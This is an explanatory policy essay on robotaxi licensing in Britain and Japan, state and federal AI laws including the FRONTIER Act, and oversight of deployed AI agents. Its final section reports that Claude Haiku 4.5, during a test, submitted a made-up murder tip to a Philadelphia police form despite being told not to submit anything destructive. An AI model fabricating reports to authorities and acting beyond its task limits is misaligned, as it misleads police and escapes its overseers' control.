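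The company needs local consent if the same service with a human driver would require a taxi or minicab licence. Every licensing authority in the proposed area must agree. In London the only one is Transport for London (TfL), which answers to the mayor. Greater Manchester has ten, all councils, and any of them could block the application, leaving the company to reapply for a smaller area. A bus-like service needs consent only where a public body controls the bus network by franchise, as TfL does in London. The DVSA must also consult road authorities and emergency services that the permit would substantially affect, but it does not need their consent.

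A licensing authority has six weeks to answer. If it doesn't respond, or refuses without giving written reasons, the Act treats it as having consented. The default is the opposite in New York and Massachusetts, where opponents win if nobody acts.

The Act does not list any grounds for refusal. The government's guidance for councils, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), suggests some subjects they might consider:

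- whether the service fits local transport plans and taxi policy
- how many cars there would be, and where they would pick people up
- what the cars would do between trips, such as cruising empty or parking
- whether the service would help people who have trouble getting around

The guidance adds that a council has "no requirement" to assess whether the car can drive safely, because national agencies do that. But the guidance has no legal force, and it does not forbid a council to consider safety. If a council refused consent and wrote "we do not believe this car is safe", it would have given written reasons, which is all the Act requires. The Act provides no specific right of appeal. The company could presumably ask a court to review the decision, but British courts generally examine whether a public body acted lawfully and rationally, not whether its decision was right.

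The council's formal answer can only be yes or no. Any bargaining over fleet size or hours has to happen before the DVSA makes its request, and that stage has no time limit.

Once the service is running, the DVSA monitors it and can restrict, suspend or withdraw the permit. Before doing so, it must notify the licensing authority and consider its views, but it does not need the authority's agreement. During the pilot period, police and councils can issue fines for traffic offences involving the cars, as they can for any other car.

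According to the government's guidance, a company that wants to add vehicles to its permit must get TfL's consent again. TfL could agree to fifty cars, watch how they affect traffic, and refuse the next fifty, but it could not remove the first fifty. Its power to limit growth is therefore most useful against a company that starts small. The London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), a report by the elected body that scrutinises the mayor, understates this power in its complaint that TfL has only "this one consenting opportunity".

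### Japan and the mayor's opinion

Japan gives local politicians less power. Since April 2023 a company has needed a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission, the body that oversees the local police. The commission must first consult the mayor of each municipality on the route, but a mayor's objection is not binding. The national transport ministry is responsible for the vehicle.

| Power over a driverless service | German state authority | Transport for London | Japanese mayor |
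|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Yes, for the operating area | Yes, through consent | No |
| Condition | Yes, attached to the approval | Only by bargaining before it consents | No |
| Stop | Yes, by revoking the area's approval | No | No |
| Right to be heard | Not needed, since it decides | Yes, before the DVSA suspends a permit | Yes, before the commission grants one |

### London at the end of 2026

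In July 2025 the transport secretary, Heidi Alexander (2025), told Parliament that the scheme would allow commercial pilots with paying passengers and no safety driver from spring 2026. The permits became available roughly on time, but no company in London has used one.

London instead got a service with a person in every driving seat. On September 3 Uber and Wayve, a British self-driving company, began carrying paying passengers under ordinary minicab licences. A licensed driver must stay ready to intervene and remains legally responsible throughout the trip (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). The service had 12 cars, on an app with 45,000 other drivers (Kersley, 2026, *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*). TfL had approved up to 15 cars for a year.

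TfL has far more control over these few supervised cars than it would have over a driverless fleet. It licenses the company, the driver and the car, which newmobility.news' *London clears Wayve and Uber for supervised robotaxi rides* (2026) calls a "triple lock". The government expects Part 5 permits to become effectively compulsory for fully driverless passenger services once the whole Act is in force. Those services will then no longer be able to operate under minicab licences, and most of TfL's control will pass to national officials.

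Two other groups want to run robotaxis in London. Waymo says it is ready to earn the city's consent. Freenow, a taxi app owned by Lyft, is testing with the Chinese company Baidu in the borough of Brent, with safety operators on board. Freenow and Baidu expect public rides in 2027 but have not said whether those will be driverless (EconoTimes, *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap*, 2026). By mid-October none of the three groups had formally applied for a permit (Wright, *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout*, 2026), so TfL had neither approved nor refused a driverless service.

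The pilots are more than six months late, and the local veto may be only part of the reason. Anonymous sources told the Financial Times that TfL was at fault for not producing the guidelines companies needed. TfL has promised to publish guidance on how it will decide, but the London Assembly's report found that it had given no date. Kersley considers blaming TfL too simple and also points to technical trouble and a political struggle at City Hall. The national government may also have contributed to the delay. Wright describes Keir Starmer's government as enthusiastic and its successor under Andy Burnham as apparently uneasy about the pace.

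A company could legally apply despite the missing guidance, and once the DVSA had put the request to TfL, TfL would have six weeks to answer. But a refusal ends the application, so a company that hopes to operate in London for decades has good reason to find out first what TfL would accept. The time limit therefore does little to prevent delay in the informal stage, when a cautious authority and a cautious company are both likely to wait.

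### Are London's objections local?

If the division of labour works, TfL should leave the car's safety to national agencies and consider how the service would affect London. Much of the local debate is about those effects. The London Assembly's transport committee worries about congestion, delayed buses, and cars that wheelchair users cannot board. Mayor Sadiq Khan has raised the possibility of capping fleet size because of concerns about traffic, air quality and drivers' livelihoods.

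The committee also doubts that the cars are safe enough. Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there, told the committee that he questioned the companies' claims. The committee was unconvinced that results from American cities would carry over to London's more complicated roads. In the London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026), the committee's chair, Caroline Russell, said she would not expect TfL to consent to full autonomy yet, citing questions about safeguarding passengers. TfL's own policy also emphasises safety, and the first of the five outcomes it expects self-driving services to support is a road network without deaths or serious injuries (TfL, 2025).

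This is partly a council intruding on a national agency's work, but the doubt is fair, because a car's safety depends on the place as well as the software. A car can be safe in Phoenix and struggle on a narrow London street full of buses and cyclists. German law makes one authority responsible for matching the approved car to the proposed roads. In Britain the Vehicle Certification Agency can limit a car to certain streets, and TfL can then refuse the same streets for the same reason, with no rule about whose judgement prevails.

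Protecting drivers' jobs is the other likely reason for a refusal. IWGB's *Sadiq Khan, Say NO to driverless cars* (2026), a petition from a union that represents minicab drivers, tells the mayor that 100,000 drivers work in London and urges him to follow New York's example. Nothing in the Act would prevent TfL from refusing on that ground, which may be a strength of the British rule. American cities often have a legal reason to disguise their motives, but TfL could state in writing that it was protecting drivers, and voters could judge it on that. In a June poll of 1,053 Londoners for the committee, 42% opposed driverless passenger cars and 29% supported them, so a refusal might well be popular.

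Nobody has yet applied for consent in London, so the consent rule has not had to settle a disagreement there. The lack of open conflict is therefore poor evidence that splitting approval between national government for the vehicle and local government for the service prevents conflict. The objections already on record suggest that any refusal would rest on both local concerns and doubts about the car itself.

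London's politicians and transport officials both regard the present division as temporary or inadequate. Christine Calderato, TfL's strategy director, told the committee that TfL has "no further ongoing role once vehicles are out on the street". The committee wants the government to let TfL itself issue and withdraw permits and set fleet limits when the full rules arrive in 2027. That would probably take new legislation, since the Act lets ministers hand their permit functions to a traffic commissioner, a national licensing official, but does not mention TfL. Parliament could just as easily reduce local control, because British councils, like American cities, have only the powers that a higher legislature gives them. A government frustrated by a refusal in London could ask Parliament to repeal the consent rule.

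## State AI laws and the federal attempt to override them

A robotaxi is in one city at a time, so a rule about San Francisco's streets mostly affects San Francisco. But a company trains an AI model once and usually releases it nationwide on the same day, so a state that regulates how the company builds the model in effect regulates it for users everywhere. The argument for a single national rule is therefore stronger for AI models than for cars. Congress has not passed one, and several states have written their own rules.

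AI laws usually distinguish a model's developer, which builds it, from its deployers, which use it in a product or organisation. A bank that uses somebody else's model to screen loan applications is a deployer. OpenAI is both, since it trains models and runs ChatGPT. The distinction matters because the main House bill targets state rules on developers and largely leaves rules on deployers to the states.

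### What three states require of developers

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers the most capable general-purpose models, called frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Each of these companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a single incident involving the model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The company has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Only the state attorney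 general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It uses the same revenue threshold but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. Its fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill only after legislators agreed to drop that ban.

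Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is similar to the other two laws and also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, which no state had required before, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These powers are modest. California's motor-vehicle department can take Waymo off the freeways, but SB 53 gives no official the power to take a model off the market, and developers don't need a permit to release one. The states have mainly gained a right to receive information, with fines for companies that withhold it. The duty to follow a published framework is a kind of condition, but the company writes the framework itself.

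### The same states override their cities

SB 53 also preempts rules that a city, county or local agency adopted on or after January 1, 2025, if they are "specifically related to the regulation of frontier developers" and concern "their management of catastrophic risk". San Francisco, for example, could not require OpenAI, which has its headquarters there, to publish a safety plan to the city's own specification. The clause would not stop the city from restricting landlords' use of rent-setting software, because that rule does not concern frontier developers or catastrophic risk.

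Texas went much further in HB 149, its 2025 AI law. The law "supersedes and preempts" any "ordinance, resolution, rule, or other regulation" that a political subdivision adopts "regarding the use of artificial intelligence systems". The clause has no cut-off date and no exception for small companies or minor rules. It covers the use of AI but not its development, so a Texas city could in theory still regulate how companies train models. But few cities would want to do that, and they are more likely to want something like New York City's law on hiring algorithms, which the clause rules out. Read literally, it could even void a city's rules on how its own staff use chatbots.

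Texas put little in place of the local rules it overrode. HB 149 mainly prohibits developing or deploying AI with intent to cause certain harms, such as encouraging suicide or discriminating unlawfully, and intent is hard to prove. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. The legislature treated driverless cars in much the same way in 2017.

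Most states overrode cities that had already regulated ride-hailing companies. California's clause on frontier developers apparently blocked local rules before any city had tried to make them. States that ask Congress to respect local experiments have quickly limited their own cities' experiments, and the federal bills would limit the states in the same way.

### The moratorium that failed in 2025

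In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI, without putting any federal rules in their place. According to a critique on the website of the Senate Commerce Committee, the bill's definition of an AI system covered nearly everything a modern computer can do, including autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and chatbots. On that reading, the bill could have suspended California's robotaxi permits and Portland's restrictions on facial recognition along with laws on AI models.

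The text contained a savings clause, but according to the critique it saved no state or local law and was "just drafted to appear as though it does". The critique is a polemic, and a court might have interpreted the clause more generously. Still, a ban this broad would have been litigated for much of its ten years.

The Senate was using a budget procedure that avoids the usual 60-vote hurdle but allows only provisions that affect federal spending or revenue. Senate drafters therefore made the ban a condition of receiving money from BEAD, a federal programme that pays for broadband networks. They revised the text repeatedly, according to the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal research group. One version was meant to affect only an additional $500 million, but the group thought it would probably put the programme's full $42.5 billion at risk.

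Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then co-sponsored a five-year compromise but turned against it. She said that until Congress passed its own protections for children and privacy, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens".

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates support for state regulation. Once the compromise had collapsed, the moratorium's supporters had nothing to gain by voting to keep it, and even Ted Cruz, its main champion, voted to remove it. But Blackburn's objection has shaped every later attempt to override state laws, because sponsors have had to say what federal protections people would get in return.

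### What the executive branch did instead

Republican leaders tried to attach a similar ban to the annual defence bill in late 2025 and failed. President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11. The order had the attorney general set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for BEAD's non-deployment funds, the money left over once a state has paid for its networks.

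On March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On July 1, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, voted 2-0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement. The statement would treat laws such as Colorado's AI Act as impliedly preempted wherever they conflict with federal regulation.

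None of these measures voids a state law by itself. Only the Constitution, a treaty, a federal statute or an agency rule that a statute authorises can displace state law. An executive order instructs federal officials, not state legislatures.

The task force can sue, but a court can strike down a state law only if the Constitution or an existing federal statute forbids it. No federal statute regulates frontier models, so the government has to rely on general arguments, such as that a state law burdens interstate commerce too heavily. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all of the farms were in other states. A First Amendment challenge to a law that compels companies to publish information may have better prospects.

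A state that loses money under the funding condition still keeps its law, but its legislature may decide that the law isn't worth the loss, which is presumably the condition's purpose. States could also challenge the condition in court, because the Constitution gives Congress, not the president, the power to attach conditions to federal grants. The White House framework has no legal effect until Congress acts on it.

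The FTC's statement is the most interesting legally. The executive order had asked the agency to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful output. The theory is that federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers, so a state that makes a model less accurate is requiring deception. If a state did that, a company might be unable to obey both laws. But requiring a company to assess a system for bias, or to tell people that a computer helped to reject them, does not force it to deceive anyone. The statement was only a proposal in July, and even a final version would be the agency's opinion, which judges need not follow.

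### Colorado changes its law

Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which the legislature had already postponed once, was the law the administration most often cited as onerous. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department both challenged the act in court. On May 14, 2026, before any judge had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, said that it "removes 'many important safety and testing requirements'", in Broadband Breakfast's account.

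The federal government can therefore see a state law weakened without winning a preemption case. It is hard to say how much the lawsuits contributed. Polis had publicly expressed reservations when he signed the original act and had asked legislators to revise it, and Colorado's technology companies had lobbied against it from the beginning. The suits gave people who already wanted a weaker law another argument and a deadline.

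In its proposed statement in July, the FTC cited as an example a Colorado law that the state had rewritten seven weeks earlier.

### From a three-year freeze to the FRONTIER Act

Unlike the president, Congress can override state AI laws. On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the draft would have preempted state laws on AI model development for three years. In exchange, large frontier developers would have had to write and carry out risk plans before releasing new models, and report critical safety incidents to a federal AI centre.

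The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, labour and civil society groups all found reasons to oppose the bill, but called it the best chance yet for significant federal action. Trahan also had to defend it against members of her own party. After seven weeks of consultation, the sponsors narrowed the bill's preemption of state laws, her office said in a statement on Capitol Releases. They introduced the new version, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23.

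The bill would regulate developers more heavily than any of the three state laws. It defines a large frontier developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. This would cover well-funded laboratories with few customers, which the states' $500 million revenue threshold excludes. Large developers would have to publish a framework, follow it and pay for an annual audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a federally licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions are adequate.

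It would also let the secretary of commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that the secretary finds to present an imminent catastrophic risk. No state has given itself this power. A provisional order could take effect immediately, without notice if the danger left no time for it, and would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could continue only on a new finding. Violating an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. The government would have to keep proving that the danger exists, whereas California's robotaxi rules keep Waymo off the freeways until the company proves that it has fixed the problem.

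Section 9(b) contains the preemption. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), no state or political subdivision may adopt or enforce a law that imposes "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosing catastrophic risks, third-party auditing and verification, and reporting incidents. Four kinds of law would survive:

- general laws that do not target AI developers
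- rules on how deployers and users use AI, provided that they place no substantive obligations on developers over building, testing or releasing a model
- laws specifically protecting minors from harm
- rules on what AI state governments buy and use

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targets. The clause's own wording is less clear. California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not "new". The developers would answer that the clause forbids states to "enforce" laws as well as adopt them, and that the ban on enforcement would be pointless if it did not apply to existing laws.

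The part on incidents is broad, covering reports to any government body of "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", whether or not the incidents are catastrophic or involve a frontier model. A state might therefore be unable to make a developer report that its model had broken into a local company's computers. H.R. 7390 would similarly limit states that want crash reports from robotaxi companies. The FRONTIER Act is more favorable to states in one respect, because a state attorney general could opt in to receive federal reports and help enforce the federal penalties.

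A state licence for new models would probably be preempted too, because the part on auditing covers requirements to obtain "approval" as a condition of developing or releasing one. A ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, like the one New York dropped, is harder to classify. Section 9(b) might not cover it, because such a ban doesn't concern disclosure, audits or incident reports. A developer would then argue that the ban was impliedly preempted because it was an obstacle to the careful federal procedure Congress had designed for stopping dangerous models.

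The bill's definition of a developer is another likely source of litigation. It includes any entity that "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" an AI model, even for internal use, and excludes only one that is "solely a deployer". A hospital that trains its own model to read scans would be a developer. The state could still regulate how the hospital uses the model on patients, but the state and the hospital would have to argue about which activities count as use and which count as development.

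### Trahan's move to a floor

Section 9(b) is ceiling preemption, which bars states from setting stricter rules than the federal law, in the three areas it covers. On November 19, after the midterm elections, Trahan published a summary of a new version that would switch to floor preemption, which would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. She had not released the full text by the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The predictions below are based on the July wording and the summary's description of floor preemption.

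| State or city measure | Bill as introduced in July | With Trahan's floor |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must publish safety plans, undergo audits or report incidents | Falls, unless a court exempts existing laws as not "new" | Stands if it is more protective than the federal rule |
| Developers need state approval to release a model | Falls | Probably stands |
| Developers may not release an unreasonably dangerous model | Arguable | Probably stands |
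| Banks must tell applicants when AI helped to reject them | Stands | Stands |
| An injured person sues a developer for negligence | Probably stands, because negligence law is general | The same |
| A city restricts local employers' use of AI | Stands, if state law allows it | The same |

The last row depends on the state. The FRONTIER Act's savings clause mentions political subdivisions by name, so cities would not need the argument that saved local tow-truck rules in *Ours Garage*. But Texas cities would gain nothing from the clause, because HB 149 has already taken away their power to regulate AI.

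Somebody would have to decide which state laws are more protective than the federal one, which can be difficult. Suppose a state requires incident reports sooner than the federal government does but asks for less detail. A court could compare the two laws as a whole or one provision at a time, and the two methods could give different answers. The federal statute on real-estate settlements, which also leaves more protective state laws in place, assigns the comparison to a federal agency. Under a president hostile to state AI laws, an agency might decide that very few of them are more protective.

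A floor would also give companies much less of what they want from a federal law. They could drop a state's weaker requirements, but these usually add little cost for a company already meeting stricter federal ones. Companies would still have to obey any stricter state requirements, so the strictest states would still set the effective standard for a company with users in every state.

### The cost of fifty rulebooks

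In November 2025, Trevor Wagener, chief economist at the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated that federal preemption of state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, on the assumption that businesses would adopt AI faster and become more productive. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate relies on CCIA's own assumptions about faster adoption and higher productivity.

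Wagener also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. This is better evidence of a patchwork, but most of the bills have little to do with frontier developers. By late 2026 three states had laws of the kind the FRONTIER Act targets, and these are similar enough that a company can largely comply by following the strictest on each point. If state law is slowing the adoption of AI, the rules for employers, banks and other deployers are the more likely cause, and the Act would not change those. It would therefore deliver only a small part of the $600 billion, whatever that figure measures.

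Commentators at the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, apply the patchwork argument to smaller firms, where it is more persuasive. Google can pay lawyers to track fifty legislatures, but a start-up selling an AI product nationwide may have to do the same with a handful of staff, and its cheapest option may be not to sell the product in some states. The thresholds in the frontier laws exempt such start-ups, but laws on deployers often don't exempt them.

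Another objection to state AI laws is that they affect people in other states. A California rule that changes how a company trains its model also changes the product for people in Ohio, because a developer cannot easily train a separate model for each state. Obernolte's bill would set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*.

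Existing state laws don't illustrate this problem well, because they mostly require companies to produce documents. People in Ohio can read a safety framework that California requires a company to publish, and they lose nothing because of the requirement. The objection would be stronger against a state that dictated what a model may say or banned its release.

### EPIC's case against the executive measures

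EPIC has opposed each of the administration's moves. Four days after the executive order, its director, Alan Butler, wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. EPIC called the March framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems" and told the FTC in July that the agency could not preempt state law.

This is hard to answer as a matter of constitutional structure. Preemption comes from Congress, where states have senators and representatives, and Congress had just refused to pass a moratorium. When the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during a labour dispute in 1952, it noted that Congress had earlier rejected an amendment that would have authorised such seizures. A president who tries to do by order what Congress has declined to enact is in a similarly weak position.

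Federal agencies regularly displace state law when a statute lets them make binding rules, as the FAA's drone rules show, so EPIC's statement about the FTC is too broad if it means that no agency can ever do so. The FTC's problem is that it proposed a policy statement rather than a binding rule. EPIC's argument also does not apply to the litigation task force, since the Justice Department may ask a court to strike down a state law it considers unconstitutional. The order can legitimately lead to more of these lawsuits, but it cannot improve the government's chances of winning them.

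None of this helps the states against an act of Congress. If Congress passed section 9(b), the question of executive overreach would no longer arise, and EPIC would have to argue that the federal rules were too weak to justify losing the state ones.

### Congress after the midterms

Congress has little time left to pass H.R. 9925. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved eleven AI bills in the summer of 2026, but that none had reached the House floor by September 17. Like H.R. 7390, H.R. 9925 will lapse in January 2027 unless it passes first, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

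Democrats won the Senate as well as the House and will control both chambers from January (Bracy, 2026, *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*). A floor is therefore much more likely to pass than it was in July, and a bare moratorium has almost no chance. But Trump can still veto any bill (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*).

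The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats might finish with 56 senators and as many as 261 House members, and that strong AI legislation was now much more likely. Even those totals would leave Democrats four votes short of the 60 that most Senate bills need, and well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto. Any AI law before 2029 will therefore probably need Republican votes and Trump's signature. Republicans will want some preemption in return, so a federal ceiling on state AI rules may come back during the bargaining.

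Senators were already discussing such an exchange before the election. In September, Republican majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also let the federal government block the release of models it judged unsafe and override state AI laws. Stan (2026), relaying a Reuters report in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the government's exact powers were unsettled and that no text was public.

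That would be permission power, or close to it, depending on whether a developer had to wait for an answer before releasing a model. In exchange, the states would lose laws that never gave them a veto. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much state law the bill would override. A federal agency that can stop a dangerous model might be worth losing SB 53's reports, but losing every state rule on hiring, lending and chatbots would be a large loss.

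Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has released her own framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The same day, a House Democrat published a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Cantwell's framework came late, but it may matter more than that suggests because she is in line to take over the committee from Cruz in January.

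Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed legislation on frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). His proposals include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

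Sacks's suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic can afford evaluators and delays that a new competitor could not. But the proposals would also restrict Anthropic, and only a national government could realistically carry out the most demanding ones. If Illinois alone imposed a 90-day wait, a company could do the work in another state.

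## Who is likely to oversee deployed AI agents

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly bind the companies that build models. They barely cover the use of AI agents to fill in forms, buy things or answer customers, and no American government requires a general permit for such use. The best evidence about who will oversee deployed agents is how the earlier disputes turned out.

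### The eight cases compared

| Case | Does the harm stay local? | Who already licensed the activity | Default if nobody acted | Could a firm enter or leave freely? | Who lobbied | Level that prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ride-hailing in Texas | Yes | Cities, through taxi licences | Disputed | Both | Uber and Lyft | State |
| Drones | Yes | Federal government | No routine flights beyond the operator's sight | Leave only | Drone and delivery firms; state attorneys general | Federal in the air, local on the ground |
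| Driverless cars in Congress | Mostly | Federal government for vehicles, states for drivers | State law stands | Depends on the state | Carmakers and Waymo; unions, trial lawyers, safety groups | States |
| Robotaxis in California | Mostly | State | Banned without permits | Leave only | Waymo and Cruise; cities | State |
| Robotaxis in Texas and Arizona | Mostly | Nobody, for the software | Allowed | Both | Waymo and General Motors | State |
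| Robotaxis in New York, Boston and Minneapolis | Mostly | State and city in New York, for tests | Banned in New York, unauthorised in Massachusetts, unclear in Minnesota | Leave only, except perhaps in Minnesota | Waymo; unions and drivers | State in New York and Massachusetts; Minnesota undecided |
| Robotaxis in Germany and Britain | Mostly | National agencies for vehicles, other bodies for taxis | Banned without both approvals | Leave only | Robotaxi firms; a drivers' union in London | Shared |
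| AI models | No | Nobody | Allowed | Both, everywhere at once | Technology trade groups; privacy groups | States so far |

States prevailed in six of the seven American cases, and where the harm fell made little difference. The harm was mostly local in every case except AI models, yet none of the American cities kept a power that its state wanted to take away.

An existing licensing role is a better guide to which level of government will have control. The FAA already licensed aircraft and pilots, and it kept control of the airspace. States already licensed drivers, and most have kept control of robotaxis. Ride-hailing is the big exception, because cities almost everywhere licensed taxis but generally lost control of ride-hailing. New York City, which enforced its licence against ride-hailing companies from the start, kept control.

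The legal default explains most of the outcomes that the licence does not. Waymo could start in Arizona because no law forbade it, but it cannot start in Boston without a law that allows it. Freedom to enter the market also matters, since Uber already had thousands of riders by the time officials reacted. Lobbying explains less than its critics suppose. Companies spent heavily in Austin's referendum and in Albany and lost both times, though Uber and Lyft then won in the Texas legislature.

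With five factors and only eight cases, a determined reader could make almost any factor look decisive. The sample is also biased because the cases were chosen from those that governments fought over. Including rental scooters would have made cities look stronger. In the spring of 2018, three companies left scooters on San Francisco's pavements without asking. The city ordered them removed and then gave permits to two other firms. Cities have also done fairly well against Airbnb, although some states have overridden them. New York City has required hosts to register since 2023, and most of its short-term listings have disappeared.

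Scooters stand on city pavements, and holiday flats are in buildings that a city can zone and inspect. These cases suggest that cities can keep authority over products that must occupy physical space they control, even if states prevail elsewhere. San Francisco's power over its airport and local power over drone hubs fit this pattern. AI agents don't need such space, so a city will probably find them harder to regulate.

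### An agent has no street

Robotaxis use streets and drones use airspace, and an official can look up who owns either. An AI agent works over a network connection, so a single task can involve several states. For example, an agent might fill in a form on a Philadelphia website while running on a server in Oregon, for a customer in Ohio, with a model from a company in California. All four states have some claim to regulate what the agent does, but none of them can observe it crossing state lines.

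Cities also get no warning before an AI agent is deployed, because it reaches every city at once and there is no local launch for a council to delay. With Waymo, Boston's council could question the company while it was still mapping the streets.

An agent usually acts through somebody else's website, and the website's owner can try to keep it out. Amazon did this in November 2025 when it sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser could log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law. It complained that Perplexity passed Comet off as an ordinary browser. Perplexity answered that an agent working for a customer has the same permission as the customer.

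In March 2026, at a preliminary stage of the case, Judge Maxine Chesney found it likely that Comet had the customers' permission but not Amazon's, and that it needed both. An appeals court had reached a similar result in 2016 about a company that logged in to Facebook with users' consent after Facebook had told it to stop. Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon accounts, but the Ninth Circuit put the order on hold while it considered an appeal.

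If her reasoning holds, the owner of any large website can block agents from it without giving a public reason. Amazon has commercial reasons to do so, since it sells advertising and has its own shopping assistant. Governments run websites too, so a city may have more control over agents through its websites than through its laws, though what happened in Philadelphia suggests that even this control is slight.

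### The false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was running a test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect tips. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude said on the form that it might have information about an unsolved murder listed there. It claimed to recall somebody "matching the description" near a street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the page contained no description of the killer.

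The notification email went to a spam folder, and nobody at the department read the tip. Anthropic found it on September 28. The police say the company told them on October 7, which Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) counts as 81 days after the tip. Anthropic's report gives the date as October 8.

Anthropic could easily have prevented this by telling the model not to submit forms. It had already told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or "submit anything destructive". Claude left the name and contact fields empty, as a frightened witness might. The police could have required a login or proof of identity, but that would have deterred some witnesses, because people who witness a murder often want to stay anonymous.

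It was harder for the police than for Anthropic to detect that a machine had written the tip. The police had the tip in their records the whole time, but nothing in the text showed that it came from a machine. Anthropic had the transcript of the test and still took ten weeks to detect it. Novaknown explains that the company began reviewing old test logs in July, starting with cybersecurity, and left "lower-risk" tests like this one until last.

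Anthropic was also the only party that could stop the test, and it did so on the day it found the tip. It then waited at least nine days before telling the city, which it says it did as soon as its technical review was complete. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, in a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

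It is hard to find a law that set a deadline. California's SB 53 requires reports of critical safety incidents, but a false tip that nobody read is very unlikely to be one. Pennsylvania makes it a crime to knowingly give police false information, but no person at Anthropic knew about this tip when the model sent it. The computer-fraud argument that helped Amazon would also be weak here, because Amazon was protecting accounts that required a password, while Philadelphia had invited the public to use its form.

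A permit for deploying agents would not have covered the case either, because Anthropic was testing the model, as Uber was testing its car in Tempe. Anthropic's test ran on other people's property without their knowledge.

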